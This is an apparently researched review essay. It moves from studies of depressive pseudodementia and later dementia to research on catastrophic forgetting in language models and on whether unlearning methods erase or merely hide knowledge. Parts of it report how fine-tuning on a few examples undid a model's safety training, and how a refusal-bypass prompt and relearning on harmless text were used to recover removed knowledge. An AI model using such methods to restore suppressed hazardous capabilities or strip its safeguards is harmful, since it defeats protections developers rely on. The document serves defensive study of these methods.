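Ronold and colleagues found signs of a state effect in mental speed. People who read simple colour words more slowly tended to have more symptoms of depression at the time, with a correlation of 0.53. Performance on the ink-colour task, which requires people to suppress the habit of reading, had almost no correlation with either current symptoms or past depression. The researchers therefore suggest that poor performance on this task may reflect a trait. They found little support for scarring, because the patients' performance did not get worse over the five years even though 17 of them had relapsed. However, people with a heavier history of depression did worse on a harder version of the task that also required switching between rules, which was the only hint of a scar.

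The evidence for a state effect is weaker than the correlation suggests. The patients' depression eased greatly, but they remained slower than the healthy group. Seven of the 23 still had mild or moderate symptoms at five years, which may have been enough to slow them. The evidence for a trait is also incomplete, because nobody had tested the patients before their first episode. A lasting effect of that episode would look the same as a weakness they had always had.

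Gülpen and colleagues followed people for much longer. They began with 137 adults aged 21 to 65 who had experienced repeated episodes of depression but were in remission. At the start, 56% scored in the impaired range in at least one of five areas of thinking. Because they were in remission, current depression can't easily explain this. Twenty years later, the researchers retested 33 of them, and 58% were impaired in at least one area. Complete results from both occasions were available for 28 people.

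In the meantime, the 28 had had an average of 3.3 further episodes and spent about 94 weeks depressed. Neither figure predicted how their thinking changed. Compared with norms for people of the same age, sex and education, they slowed by about half a standard deviation on two measures of speed, but their learning and memory improved by about one standard deviation. Part of that gain may be statistical, because people who score unusually low once tend to score closer to the average the next time.

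This is encouraging for people with recurrent depression, but it doesn't rule out scarring. The participants had already had a median of four episodes before the first test, and most of the harm may have happened by then. There was no healthy comparison group, and with only 28 people the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. They call their analysis exploratory. A further problem is that 109 people took the first set of tests but not the second. Their initial scores were similar to those of the people who came back, but that doesn't show what happened to them over the next 20 years, and anyone who had developed dementia would have been less likely to return. None of the 33 reported a neurodegenerative disease.

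By contrast, Kriesche and colleagues report that people with more episodes tended to have greater deficits in the studies they reviewed. Scarring would produce this pattern, but so would a trait if people with weaker cognitive abilities relapse more often.

A Swedish study supports the idea of a state effect, provided that patients have enough time to recover. Pantzar, Atti and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of psychiatric history on cognitive performance in old-age depression*, tested 38 people who had once been in hospital for depression and had since recovered. Their average age was 68, and their last admission was on average 15.6 years earlier. They did as well as healthy people of similar age, while currently depressed people did worse on tests of speed, attention and planning. Studies that test for recovery after a few months may stop too soon. But Pantzar and colleagues tested everyone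 only once, and the recovered group may have done well because their illness had been milder, since they had spent an average of 41 days in hospital, compared with 175 for currently depressed patients with a history of admissions.

None of these people had pseudodementia. Ronold's patients were about 30 years old, Gülpen's were in remission when the study began, and Pantzar excluded anyone with dementia. The participants' problems were mostly far milder than those of a patient who seems to have dementia. The three studies make it plausible that some deficits after pseudodementia began before the depression and that others fade over years, but they cannot show how common either is.

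### Why dementia may follow

Alexopoulos and colleagues think some of their patients were already in the early stages of a dementing disease when they became depressed. On this account, both the disease and the depression lower a patient's score. The disease causes a small loss, which the person could still make up for when well, and the depression causes a much larger one. Treatment removes the effect of the depression, so the score returns to near normal while the disease continues. Years later, the disease is severe enough to cause dementia by itself.

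The timing of depression fits this explanation. Brodaty reports that depression in late life raises the risk of dementia considerably, but the evidence on depression in middle age is weaker. In Pantzar's study, 31% of the people who first became depressed after age 60 were diagnosed with dementia within six years, compared with 5% of those who had recovered from an earlier depression. The people with late depression were also about 12 years older, which must account for part of the difference.

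Depression might also cause dementia. It can raise levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and long exposure may shrink the temporal lobes, which are essential for memory. Brodaty and colleagues tested for long-term harm by comparing 71 people who had been in hospital with depression 25 years earlier with 50 who had been there for surgery. Ten of the former psychiatric patients had dementia, and none of the surgical patients did. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly on any cognitive test. If depression gradually damaged everyone's brain, the psychiatric patients should have scored somewhat worse as a group. It looks more as though a minority developed a disease and the rest were largely unharmed.

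The most common type in that study was vascular dementia, which results from damage to the brain's blood vessels. This suggests that the depression and the dementia share a cause. Neațu and colleagues describe how vascular damage can cut connections between the regions that regulate mood, and the same damage can impair thinking. The 78-year-old man's scan would fit this account. Depression would then be an early result of the vascular disease, not the cause of the later dementia, and treating the depression would not repair the blood vessels.

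Finally, depression and dementia are both common in old age, so some patients will have one after the other as separate illnesses, by coincidence. But if this were the only explanation, dementia would be about as common after pseudodementia as after depression with normal thinking. In the two studies with a comparison group, it was roughly four times as common, so coincidence may explain individual cases but not the overall pattern.

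These explanations can be true of different patients, or even of the same one. David Steffens, a psychiatrist at the University of Connecticut, says in MDedge's *Late-life depression can be dementia prodrome* that it is unclear whether late-life depression is a risk factor for dementia or a prodrome of it (an early stage, before the typical symptoms appear), and that it could be both. A study that begins when patients are already old and depressed can hardly separate the two, because the brain disease may have started decades earlier.

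Psychiatrists have also argued about what the outcome studies mean for the concept of pseudodementia. In 2000, Reifler published *A case of mistaken identity: pseudodementia is really predementia*. McNeil replied the next year with *No mistaken identity: pseudodementia is real and treatable*. In McNeil's own study, none of the 13 patients had developed dementia after three years and seven had improved, which is among the best evidence against Reifler's view. The best evidence for it comes from the studies by Sáez-Fonseca and by Kral and Emery, in which most patients developed dementia.

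"Predementia" fairly describes many patients in their late seventies, but not Kiloh's younger patients, nearly all of whom were free of dementia when Sachdev and colleagues last saw them. It is also too strong a term for the 53% in Connors's review who no longer met the criteria for dementia, though some of them may have developed it after the studies ended.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Mahendra (1985), in *Depression and dementia*, says a separate word was needed because dementia used to be defined as irreversible. If dementia means a severe loss of mental abilities, whatever its cause or outcome, these patients did have dementia for a time. Brown likewise suggests in *Psychiatric Times* that the dementia that comes with depression may not be "pseudo" at all.

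Reifler's and McNeil's titles conflict less than they seem to, because a condition can be both an early stage of dementia and treatable. Shraberg's patient gained 13 points of verbal IQ, though some deficits remained. Alexopoulos and Sáez-Fonseca, whose results favour Reifler, recommend a thorough examination for dementia and regular check-ups after recovery, rather than giving up on such patients.

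## When a model forgets while learning something new, what has it lost?

Researchers who train neural networks have had a similar dispute about whether a lost ability is gone. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen described how a network can lose much of what it has learned when it trains on something new, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of forgetting in language models, defines it as the degradation of earlier knowledge during training on new data. But the classical studies it reviews typically measured accuracy on earlier tasks. A fall in accuracy is behavioural forgetting, and it does not show what has happened to the knowledge.

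The natural explanation for forgetting was that new training overwrites old knowledge. A network keeps everything it knows in the same weights, and fine-tuning changes those weights to reduce errors on the new data alone, without protecting the values that old answers depend on. According to Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, traditional methods were based on the assumption that a fall in performance was a direct sign of lost knowledge. They were therefore designed to hold the old weights in place or to mix old examples into the new training, a technique called replay.

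Some early results did not fit this explanation. Hinton and Plaut reported in 1987 that a small network could regain forgotten associations after being retrained on only some of the others. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024) added to the doubt about modern language models. Palit and colleagues recount that in this paper, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan restored lost capabilities with a different prompt, so those capabilities must have survived the fine-tuning.

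### The first 150 steps

Zheng and colleagues called this kind of loss spurious forgetting. They describe a model's performance as "task alignment" plus underlying knowledge, where task alignment is the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of task, such as answering a question in a set format. This isn't literal addition, since a model needs both.

The timing of the loss is their best evidence. At many points during the training on new people, they ran their recovery test, which briefly retrains the model on other old questions. Over the first 150 steps, accuracy after retraining stayed close to 100% while ordinary accuracy collapsed. Accuracy after retraining then slipped to 96% over the rest of the 62,500 steps. If lost knowledge had caused the collapse, the two scores should have fallen together.

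The two scores measure slightly different things. The ordinary score is the probability the model gave to the first token (a word or piece of one) of the right answer, whereas the recovery test required the whole answer. The stricter test produced the higher score, so the difference in scoring cannot explain the gap. The retraining was one pass over questions about tens of thousands of people, which is brief only compared with the original training.

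Zheng and colleagues then found that the first 150 steps moved the weights in much the same directions as the earlier training on the question format. During those steps, the error on old questions rose steeply and the error on new ones fell. They conclude that the model began by undoing its old alignment. Later steps moved the weights in very different directions, especially in the lower layers, which process the text first.

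Instability at the start of training does not explain the collapse. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights. When the researchers cut it to a tenth, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps instead of 200. The collapse was much weaker when the model had only 20 new people to learn, probably because such a small task required little change. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) likewise concludes that training is most likely to damage existing abilities while the error on the new task is high, usually early in training.

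A similar loss may explain some poor benchmark results. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on mathematics problems. At the higher of two learning rates, the model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 84% to 9%. They class this as catastrophic forgetting of general ability. But guessing would score about 50%, so a model that had only forgotten how to read the passages should have scored far more than 9%. It had probably stopped answering in a form that the test accepted.

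### Preventing the early loss

If the early training steps do the damage by changing the lower layers, keeping those layers fixed should help. Zheng and colleagues froze the lowest layers and the input embeddings, which turn each token into numbers, and trained the rest. They compared this with replay and with elastic weight consolidation, an older method that penalises changes to weights that seem important for earlier tasks.

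| Method | Accuracy on old questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Freezing seven layers and stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing works without the old data, which developers often no longer have. But the recovery test had brought back about 96% of the answers, so freezing closed only about two-fifths of the gap between 11% and what the model had retained.

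The right number of layers to freeze depends on how much the model has to learn. In the experiment where ten examples undermined the safety training of Llama 2, freezing six layers reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 99.8% to 1.2%. When a model had to learn a series of corrected facts, freezing one layer after the first batch raised its success rate from 62% to 71%, while freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51%. Zheng and colleagues also offer a proof that freezing helps, but it covers a simplified stack of linear layers and compares upper limits on how far the output can move, not how far it does move.

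The place to intervene is sometimes a model's output weights rather than its lower layers. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on Korean text and froze one group of weights at a time to see how much forgetting each group caused. They measured forgetting by how much worse the models became at predicting material such as English text and code. Freezing part of the output embeddings, the weights that set how strongly the model favours each token as the next one, reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% in five of six models. The frozen weights belonged mostly to tokens that were rare in the Korean text. Freezing the corresponding part of the input embeddings made almost no difference.

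The forgetting happens because training slightly lowers a token's score whenever it is not the next one in the text. For a token that almost never appears, nearly all of these changes go in the same direction, and Adam, a common training algorithm, enlarges them into full-sized steps. Han and colleagues prevented between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven models by damping those steps during training, but when they edited the same embeddings after training, they undid less than 5% of it.

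The two sets of results are compatible. Zheng's old and new questions shared a format and drew on the same lists of cities, universities and companies, so the new data omitted few relevant tokens. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two of their models on English instructions, whose vocabulary was also familiar, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting. So where the damage occurs seems to depend partly on which tokens the new data omit.

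### Old facts that return without practice

In an experiment by Palit and colleagues, a model regained old facts while training only on new ones. They first split the possible answers to each question at random into two halves. Then they trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on biographies of 4,000 invented people until it recalled every fact, and afterward on biographies of 500 new invented people.

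The researchers split the hometowns into two halves, with, say, Boston in one and Denver in the other. The first 2,000 people had hometowns from the Boston half, while the other 2,000 and all 500 new people had hometowns from the Denver half. The researchers split employers, universities and other details the same way.

Recall of the Boston-half people fell to 12% within about 50 steps, before the model had learned half of the new facts. It then partly recovered, and later declined slowly. Recall of the Denver-half people fell little during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly for everyone, without a collapse.

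At the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer above every other answer from the same half for 86% of the Boston-half facts. Asked about someone from Boston, it might name Denver, but it would usually rank Boston above any other city in the Boston half. The errors came mostly from a whole group of new answers outranking the correct ones, rather than from the model confusing the Boston-half answers with one another.

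### Why the old facts move together

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that forgets in the same way. It is an associative memory, which links keys to values. A key stands for a person and a question, and a value is the answer. The key of fact i is

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i.

All keys share the component μ, because questions about different people's hometowns look much alike, while e_i is a random component specific to each fact. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys share. The first layer turns each key into a list of numbers called a hidden state, h_i. A normalisation step rescales every hidden state to the same length, and the second layer turns the result into a score for each possible answer.

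Training on new facts changes the first layer, and every old fact passes through that layer too. To a good approximation, the hidden state h_a of any old fact a then moves according to

dh_a/dt = −α · δ̄,

where t is training time and δ̄ is the average error signal of the new facts. The error signal of a new fact is the direction in which a change to its hidden state would increase its error fastest. In words, all old states move together, in the direction that reduces the errors the new facts have in common, and they move faster the more the keys share.

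For example, suppose each state consists of two numbers. The first measures the pull towards Denver-half answers, and the second distinguishes one fact from another. Suppose four new facts have the error signals (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their average is (−1, 0), because the second numbers cancel. If α is 0.5, every old state moves by (0.5, 0) per unit of time. If the errors stay the same for four units of time, an old fact at (0, 1) moves to (2, 1) and another at (0, −1) moves to (2, −1). The two facts are as far apart as before, but the model now favours Denver-half answers for both.

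If the new answers came from both halves, two of the four signals might instead begin with +1. The average would then be (0, 0), and the old states would not move together in either direction. In the simulations, the old states still moved in this case, but no more toward one half than the other.

The same model explains why the collapse comes before the new facts are learned. The error that all new facts share acts on every state with weight α, while the error of a single new fact acts on its own state with weight 1/N, where N is the number of new facts. The simulations used α = 0.5 and N = 128, so the shared error had 64 times the weight. The model therefore learns which half the new answers belong to long before it learns each person's answer.

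### Why the shift reverses and the erosion does not

Normalisation makes the shift worse at first and later reverses it. Suppose for simplicity that it rescales every state to length 1. The old fact at (0, 1) already has that length, but after the shift to (2, 1) it is rescaled to about (0.89, 0.45). The second coordinate, which identifies the fact, has shrunk by more than half, although the shift itself left it unchanged.

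The new facts undergo the same shift. Early in training, their individual parts point to wrong answers, so training enlarges the shift, which shrinks those parts after normalisation and reduces the error. Once the model has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers. Shrinking them would now increase the error, so training reduces the shift for new and old facts alike. If the shift falls from 2 to 0.5, the old fact becomes about (0.45, 0.89) after normalisation, and the model can recall it again.

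Palit and colleagues express this as a condition. Let s be the size of the shift and σ the size of a new fact's individual part. Let g be the advantage that the shared direction gives the right answer over the model's current prediction, and let m be the same advantage from the individual part. The shift grows when

σ · g − s · m

is positive and shrinks when it is negative. For example, let σ be 1 and s be 2. Before the model has learned the new facts, g might be 0.2 and m might be −1, which gives 2.2, so the shift grows. Afterwards g is close to 0 and m might be 1, which gives −2, so the shift shrinks. Without normalisation, the term with m disappears and nothing pulls the shift back. When the researchers removed normalisation from the simple network, the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

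The Transformer behaved as this account predicts. Recall reached its low point between step 34 and step 100, depending on the learning rate and the number of examples per step. But at each low point the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts. Recovery therefore depended on how many new facts the model had learned, not on the number of steps. Recall fell further at higher learning rates, which the equations do not explain.

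The slow decline comes from small terms that the first equation leaves out. The specific part of each new key overlaps slightly, by chance, with that of each old key, so every new fact also shifts every old fact slightly in its own way. Nothing reverses these shifts, and they accumulate for as long as the model makes errors on the new facts. When the simple network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as the answer of a random new fact. This slow interference between particular facts is much closer to the old idea of overwriting.

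Preventing the collapse does little to stop this erosion. When Palit and colleagues blocked the shared part of every update in the simple network, the collapse disappeared, but recall of the old facts after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% without the block. They also tried replaying 16 of the 128 old facts and measured recall of the other 112. At the low point, replay raised recall of those facts from 17% to 50%, but by the end it raised recall only from 54% to 62%. A developer who tested replay only during the collapse would greatly overestimate its lasting benefit.

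### Bringing the facts back

If a common shift hides the old facts, removing it should restore them. In the Transformer, Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in the old facts' scores and subtracted it from each fact's scores. Recall at the low point rose from 12% to nearly perfect, and only the slow decline remained. In a second Transformer, with the additional processing layers that most language models have, recall rose from 53% to 99%. These results support the explanation, but the method is not a practical repair because it requires the old facts' scores from before fine-tuning.

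One method removes the strongest component of the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. It requires the old weights but no old facts. In OLMo 2 1B, it was applied to 112 matrices, and the component typically made up about 15% of the change, measured by squared size. Before fine-tuning, the model had recalled 87% of the 422 old facts in the test.

| New material and training step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, after removal | New facts, as trained | New facts, after removal |
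|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, step 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people, step 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products, step 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products, step 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size changed nothing, so the improvement depended on which component the researchers removed. The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts, so it might only have undone part of the training. To check, they compared each edited model with an earlier, unedited one that knew as many of the new facts. When both knew two-thirds of the new product facts, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and the unedited one 72%. The edit therefore did more than undo training, though its advantage at that point was modest.

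Continued training brought back some old facts only when the new material was about invented people. A made-up name gives no clue to a person's employer, so the shared direction stops helping once the model has found the right group of answers. A product's name often gives a clue to its maker, as with car models and carmakers, so the shared direction remains useful and training never removes the shift. The similarities that help a model learn new facts quickly may therefore also keep old facts hidden.

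Fine-tuning can also bring out facts that the model seemed not to have learned. In the first 25 to 30 steps, recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%, although none of them appeared in the training data. The model had got 54 facts wrong beforehand. For 47 of these, it had already ranked the right answer first among the possible answers, but had ranked a continuation that wasn't an answer even higher. The new documents always gave an answer at that point in the sentence, so training on them made the model more likely to give one too.

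### How far the explanation reaches

Palit and colleagues describe their simple network as deliberately extreme and expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on real data. They tested only one pretrained model, with about a billion parameters, and the invented people and real products differ in more than what their names reveal.

They also suggest that the common shift may be one form of the lost task alignment that Zheng and colleagues described, but the match is imperfect. In Zheng's experiment, the old and new people had details from the same lists. Palit's models forgot only gradually under that condition, whereas Zheng's model collapsed within 150 steps. A push towards a new group of answers cannot easily explain this collapse, so fine-tuning can probably hide knowledge in more than one way.

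The slow loss doesn't necessarily mean that the old facts were erased, either. After 400 fine-tuning steps on invented people, the edited OLMo model recalled 70% of the old facts, 17 percentage points fewer than before fine-tuning. Removing one component from each matrix is a crude repair, and a better one might restore some of the facts still missing. Palit and colleagues show that the slow loss persists under their interventions, but they don't show that the weights have lost all information about the answers.

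A separate line of work also found a fast loss followed by a slow one. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a network on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half of the rules. The network soon stopped producing the other half, but it could still interpret those rules when they appeared in a sequence. It lost this ability only after far more training.

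Luo and colleagues trace the slow loss to a different cause, the random choice of examples at each training step. This keeps the weights jittering after the output has settled, and over time they drift away from their old values. A steady push moves a weight in proportion to the number of steps, while jitter moves it in proportion to the square root of that number. If the learning rate falls to a tenth, a loss caused by a steady push should therefore take ten times as many steps, and a loss caused by jitter should take a hundred times as many. Over a tenfold range of learning rates, the fast loss scaled as expected for a steady push, and the slow loss scaled as expected for jitter.

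This kind of drift could continue after the model has learned the new material, whereas Palit's fact-specific changes fade as the errors on the new facts disappear. Both processes may occur in the same model. Either way, longer fine-tuning can turn a loss that began as suppression into lasting damage.

Luo and colleagues saw the same order of events in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal response to French sentences deteriorated only after that. Retraining that started immediately before this deterioration restored the model's French, while retraining that started afterwards worked much less well. In two larger models that write computer code, they found a similar separation only in some cases.

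## When knowledge is removed on purpose, does it return, and what stays missing?

Most unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning, so they may hide knowledge without erasing it, as ordinary fine-tuning often does. The developer specifies the desired result with a loss function, a measure of error that training reduces. It usually has two parts:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain.

The first part falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, the second falls as it gets better at the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither part measures how much information about the forget set remains in the weights.

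### Four ways to make a model forget

Ordinary training increases p(y | x), the probability that the model gives to the right answer y after the question x. Gradient ascent does the opposite. It minimises the average, over the forget set, of

L_GA = log p(y | x).

This is meant to reverse the original training, but the logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss can always fall further. Cutting the probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the updates do not shrink once the model has stopped giving the answer, and that the model soon produces gibberish.

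Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), uses the loss

L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the answer and β is a constant. This loss cannot fall below zero, and the updates shrink as the answer becomes less likely. If β is 1 and the probability has fallen from 80% to 0.8%, an example has only about 2% of the influence that it would have in gradient ascent. On TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when a model had to forget half of the data.

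Gradient ascent and NPO both target the probability of particular answers. Any change that makes those answers unlikely will reduce the loss, including a change in the last layers that leaves the knowledge in earlier layers intact.

A third method trains the model on random answers. If ỹ is a random answer, the loss is

L_RL = −log p(ỹ | x).

This should imitate a model that never saw the forget set and has to guess. But a model can learn to give a wrong answer without losing the right one.

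Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, changes the hidden states inside the model. Let h(x) be the hidden state at a chosen layer for a text x, and h₀(x) the same state in the original model. The loss is

L_RMU = ‖h(x_f) − c · u‖² + λ · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²,

where x_f is a text from the forget set, x_r is a text from the retain set, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its size. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains, training steers the hidden states of forget texts towards this random target and keeps those of retain texts where they were. Later layers then receive a meaningless state whenever the topic comes up. The facts may still be in the weights, and the model must still tell the two kinds of text apart to treat them differently. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*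 attributes most of the method's effect to this disruption, although some of the knowledge stayed out of reach even without it.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) states the general suspicion as a conjecture: existing methods suppress the output while the hidden states keep the knowledge.

### Removal followed by relearning

Xu and colleagues tested all four methods in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. Their main models were Yi-6B, from which they tried to remove computer code and abstracts of scientific papers, and Qwen-2.5-7B, from which they tried to remove mathematics problems. They made either a single removal request or a series of up to 100, each applied to the model that resulted from the previous one.

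For relearning after each removal, they used data from the forget set, the retain set or unrelated text, matching the amount to the size of the forget set.

A single removal using random labels lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set by less than five points, which left little for relearning to restore. A single removal using gradient ascent lowered it by 14 to 21 points. Relearning generally restored most of the lost accuracy.

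Repeated removal produced much larger losses. Xu and colleagues sort the results into four regimes by whether the loss is catastrophic and whether it is reversible. A loss is catastrophic if accuracy falls substantially on the retain set as well as the forget set. It is reversible if relearning brings accuracy on the forget set back to near its original level. The table shows an example of each regime from Yi-6B, with accuracy before removal, after removal and after relearning.

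| Regime | Method | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | Gradient ascent with a retain term, one request | 78.9% → 71.0% → about 77% | 65.5% → 58.5% → about 65% |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, low learning rate | 78.9% → 9.1% → 80.0% | 65.5% → 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, high learning rate | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% |
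| Seemingly irreversible, not catastrophic | Gradient ascent on selected weights, 50 requests | 78.9% → 37.8% → 46.9% | 65.5% → 55.9% → 58.3% |

After 100 requests, gradient ascent seemed to have destroyed the model at both learning rates. Yet the model recovered completely at the low rate and hardly at all at a rate six times as high. Accuracy after removal was a poor indicator of this difference in recovery.

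The model relearned on the forget set and was then tested on the same set, so its recovery to 80.0% does not prove that it had kept the material. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations introduce substantial new information into the model.

Recovery after training on other data is stronger evidence that the knowledge remained. In one experiment, 100 unlearning requests with gradient ascent reduced Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set to zero. Relearning on the forget set raised it to 79.2%, on the same amount of retain data to 75.9%, and on unrelated text to 65.7%. The unrelated text did not teach the model the forgotten abstracts and programs. However, a model can predict much of an abstract or program it has never seen, so part of this recovery must be a return of general skill. Testing a model never trained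 on the forget set would show how large that part is, but Xu and colleagues do not report such a test.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does include a retrained model, in a test on TOFU's invented authors. Models that had unlearned the authors through gradient ascent or NPO quickly regained the answers when trained on them again. The retrained model resisted relearning better than any unlearned model, which suggests that the unlearned models had kept something that made relearning easier.

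Prompting was a poor test of what knowledge remained. After a similar removal by gradient ascent, Xu and colleagues tried rephrased inputs, a standard prompt for bypassing refusals, and five examples from the forget set. Accuracy never rose above 0.03%, but relearning restored it to 78.2%.

### A partial recovery, step by step

One NPO result shows why a residual deficit should be interpreted carefully. Yi-6B was trained on 100 removal requests at the high learning rate and then retrained on the forget set.

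| | Original | After removal | After relearning | Loss | Recovery | Residual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 78.9% | 37.8% | 57.0% | 41.1 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| Retain set | 65.5% | 37.9% | 45.6% | 27.6 | 7.7 | 19.9 |

Relearning reversed 47% of the loss on the forget set, leaving a deficit of 21.9 points. Most of that deficit is probably general damage rather than erased knowledge, because the retain set still had a deficit of 19.9 points, though nobody had tried to remove that material. As a share of the original score, the retain set's remaining deficit was slightly larger (30%, against 28% for the forget set).

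Other tests support this reading. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 39.6% to 1.0% during removal and was 0.6% after relearning. Its score on common-sense questions fell from 73.1% to 62.2% during removal, and relearning, which was meant to restore a different ability, lowered it further to 51.8%.

RMU left a more specific deficit at the same learning rate. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 2.3% and recovered to 45.5%, leaving a residual deficit of 33.4 points. Accuracy on the retain set fell to 5.1% and recovered to 56.8%, leaving a deficit of 8.7 points. Most of the lasting loss was therefore in the material that the researchers wanted to remove.

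Even this may not be erasure. A model that had never seen the forget set could learn from it normally, and might score more than 45.5% after the same relearning. If so, RMU had made the material unusually hard to learn, perhaps because some of its disruption of the hidden states remained.

### What changes inside the model

To look for damage that accuracy does not show, Xu and colleagues compared the hidden states of the original, unlearned and relearned models on the same texts. At each layer, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main direction, along which the states vary most. "PCA similarity" is the cosine of the angle between the main directions before and after the change. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

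"PCA shift" measures how far the average state moves along the original model's two main directions. If it moves 3 units along one and 4 along the other, the distance at that layer is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The mean PCA distance is the average of this distance over all layers.

The study also used centred kernel alignment (CKA) and Fisher information. CKA compares which texts the two models represent as similar to each other. A value near 1 means the pattern is almost unchanged, and a value near 0 means little of it remains. Fisher information uses the squared slope of the log-probability to estimate how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight. If most values fall sharply and stay low, the predictions have become less sensitive to the weights.

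After a single removal with gradient ascent, all four measures stayed close to the original model's. After 100 removal requests, the two models with similar accuracy differed in mean PCA distance, which was 11.5 for the one that later recovered and 133.2 for the one that did not. Relearning reduced these distances to 1.4 and 104.6.

Accuracy can be low even when the hidden states have barely changed, because a model answers by choosing the option with the highest score in its last layer. Suppose the right answer to every question has a score of 5.0 and the best wrong answer has 4.8. If unlearning lowers the score of each right answer by 0.4, accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. The earlier layers may work as before, and a small correction at the end would restore every answer.

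In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) made image classifiers forget one class of image, then updated only the output layer, without using any real images. Several models recognised the class again, so their earlier layers could still separate it from the others. But a model that has never seen a class may also have learned features that help to recognise it. Recovery exceeded that of a matched model retrained without that class for only some of the unlearning methods.

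Xu and colleagues use a simplified network to explain why larger changes across many layers are harder to undo. Suppose unlearning changes the effect of each of 32 layers by a fraction ε. The separate changes add up to 32ε, and the interactions between pairs of layers add 496ε². If ε is 0.001, these are 3.2% and 0.05%, so the interactions hardly matter. If ε is 0.1, they are 320% and 496%, so the interactions contribute more than the separate changes. This makes lasting damage plausible, but it does not show that the information is gone.

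The PCA distance is not a reliable scale for comparing removal methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one removal by gradient ascent produced a distance of 1.79, and relearning raised accuracy on the forget set to 73.2%. A removal by NPO produced a smaller distance, 1.26, but relearning raised accuracy only to 43.6%.

The measure also covers only the average movement along two directions, so it could miss the loss of individual facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that existing methods mostly change the dominant directions in the hidden states, which relearning easily restores. Changes to minor directions are harder to reverse, but a measure based on the two main directions would largely miss them.

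### When relearning fails

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the models that most clearly failed to recover the removed knowledge had lost other abilities too. Gradient ascent at the high learning rate left Yi-6B with 2.1% accuracy on the forget set, even after retraining on the same material. It also scored 0% on GSM8K and 19.7% on five-choice common-sense questions, where guessing would give about 20%.

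Erasure alone would not explain a failure to relearn the material, because a model never trained on the forget set can still learn new abstracts and programs. The failure therefore suggests that the model has lost more general abilities. It may also have lost the information in the forget set, but the test cannot show this, because the model can no longer produce much of the information it still holds.

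The number of removal requests can matter as much as the learning rate. Qwen-2.5-7B originally solved 80.1% of the GSM8K problems. Six requests with gradient ascent reduced its score to zero, and relearning restored it to 77.8%. After 100 requests at the same learning rate, the score stayed at zero even with relearning. Random labels and NPO also left the model at zero after 100 requests and relearning, so a developer who tested only the first few removals would miss this failure to recover.

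The best candidate for targeted erasure combined gradient ascent and a retain term with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. After 50 unlearning requests and relearning, Yi-6B still had a deficit of 32.0 points on the forget set but only 7.2 on the retain set, and the model remained usable.

However, this relearning was unusually mild, using only retain data and half as much of it as the standard budget allowed. In the earlier experiment with plain gradient ascent, accuracy rose to just 45% with retain data amounting to 60% of the forget set, but to 76% with the full amount. Stopping that test halfway would have made the loss look irreversible too.

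A second test of WAGLE used the full amount of unrelated text and a higher learning rate. Accuracy on the forget set rose only from 27.8% to 31.5%, whereas the same kind of relearning had brought a model unlearned with plain gradient ascent back to 65.7%. This loss was clearly harder to reverse, and results with two other models were similar. But none of these tests used the forget set, and in the main experiments a tenth of it had restored performance. Xu and colleagues therefore call the loss only "seemingly irreversible".

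### Harmless text can bring knowledge back

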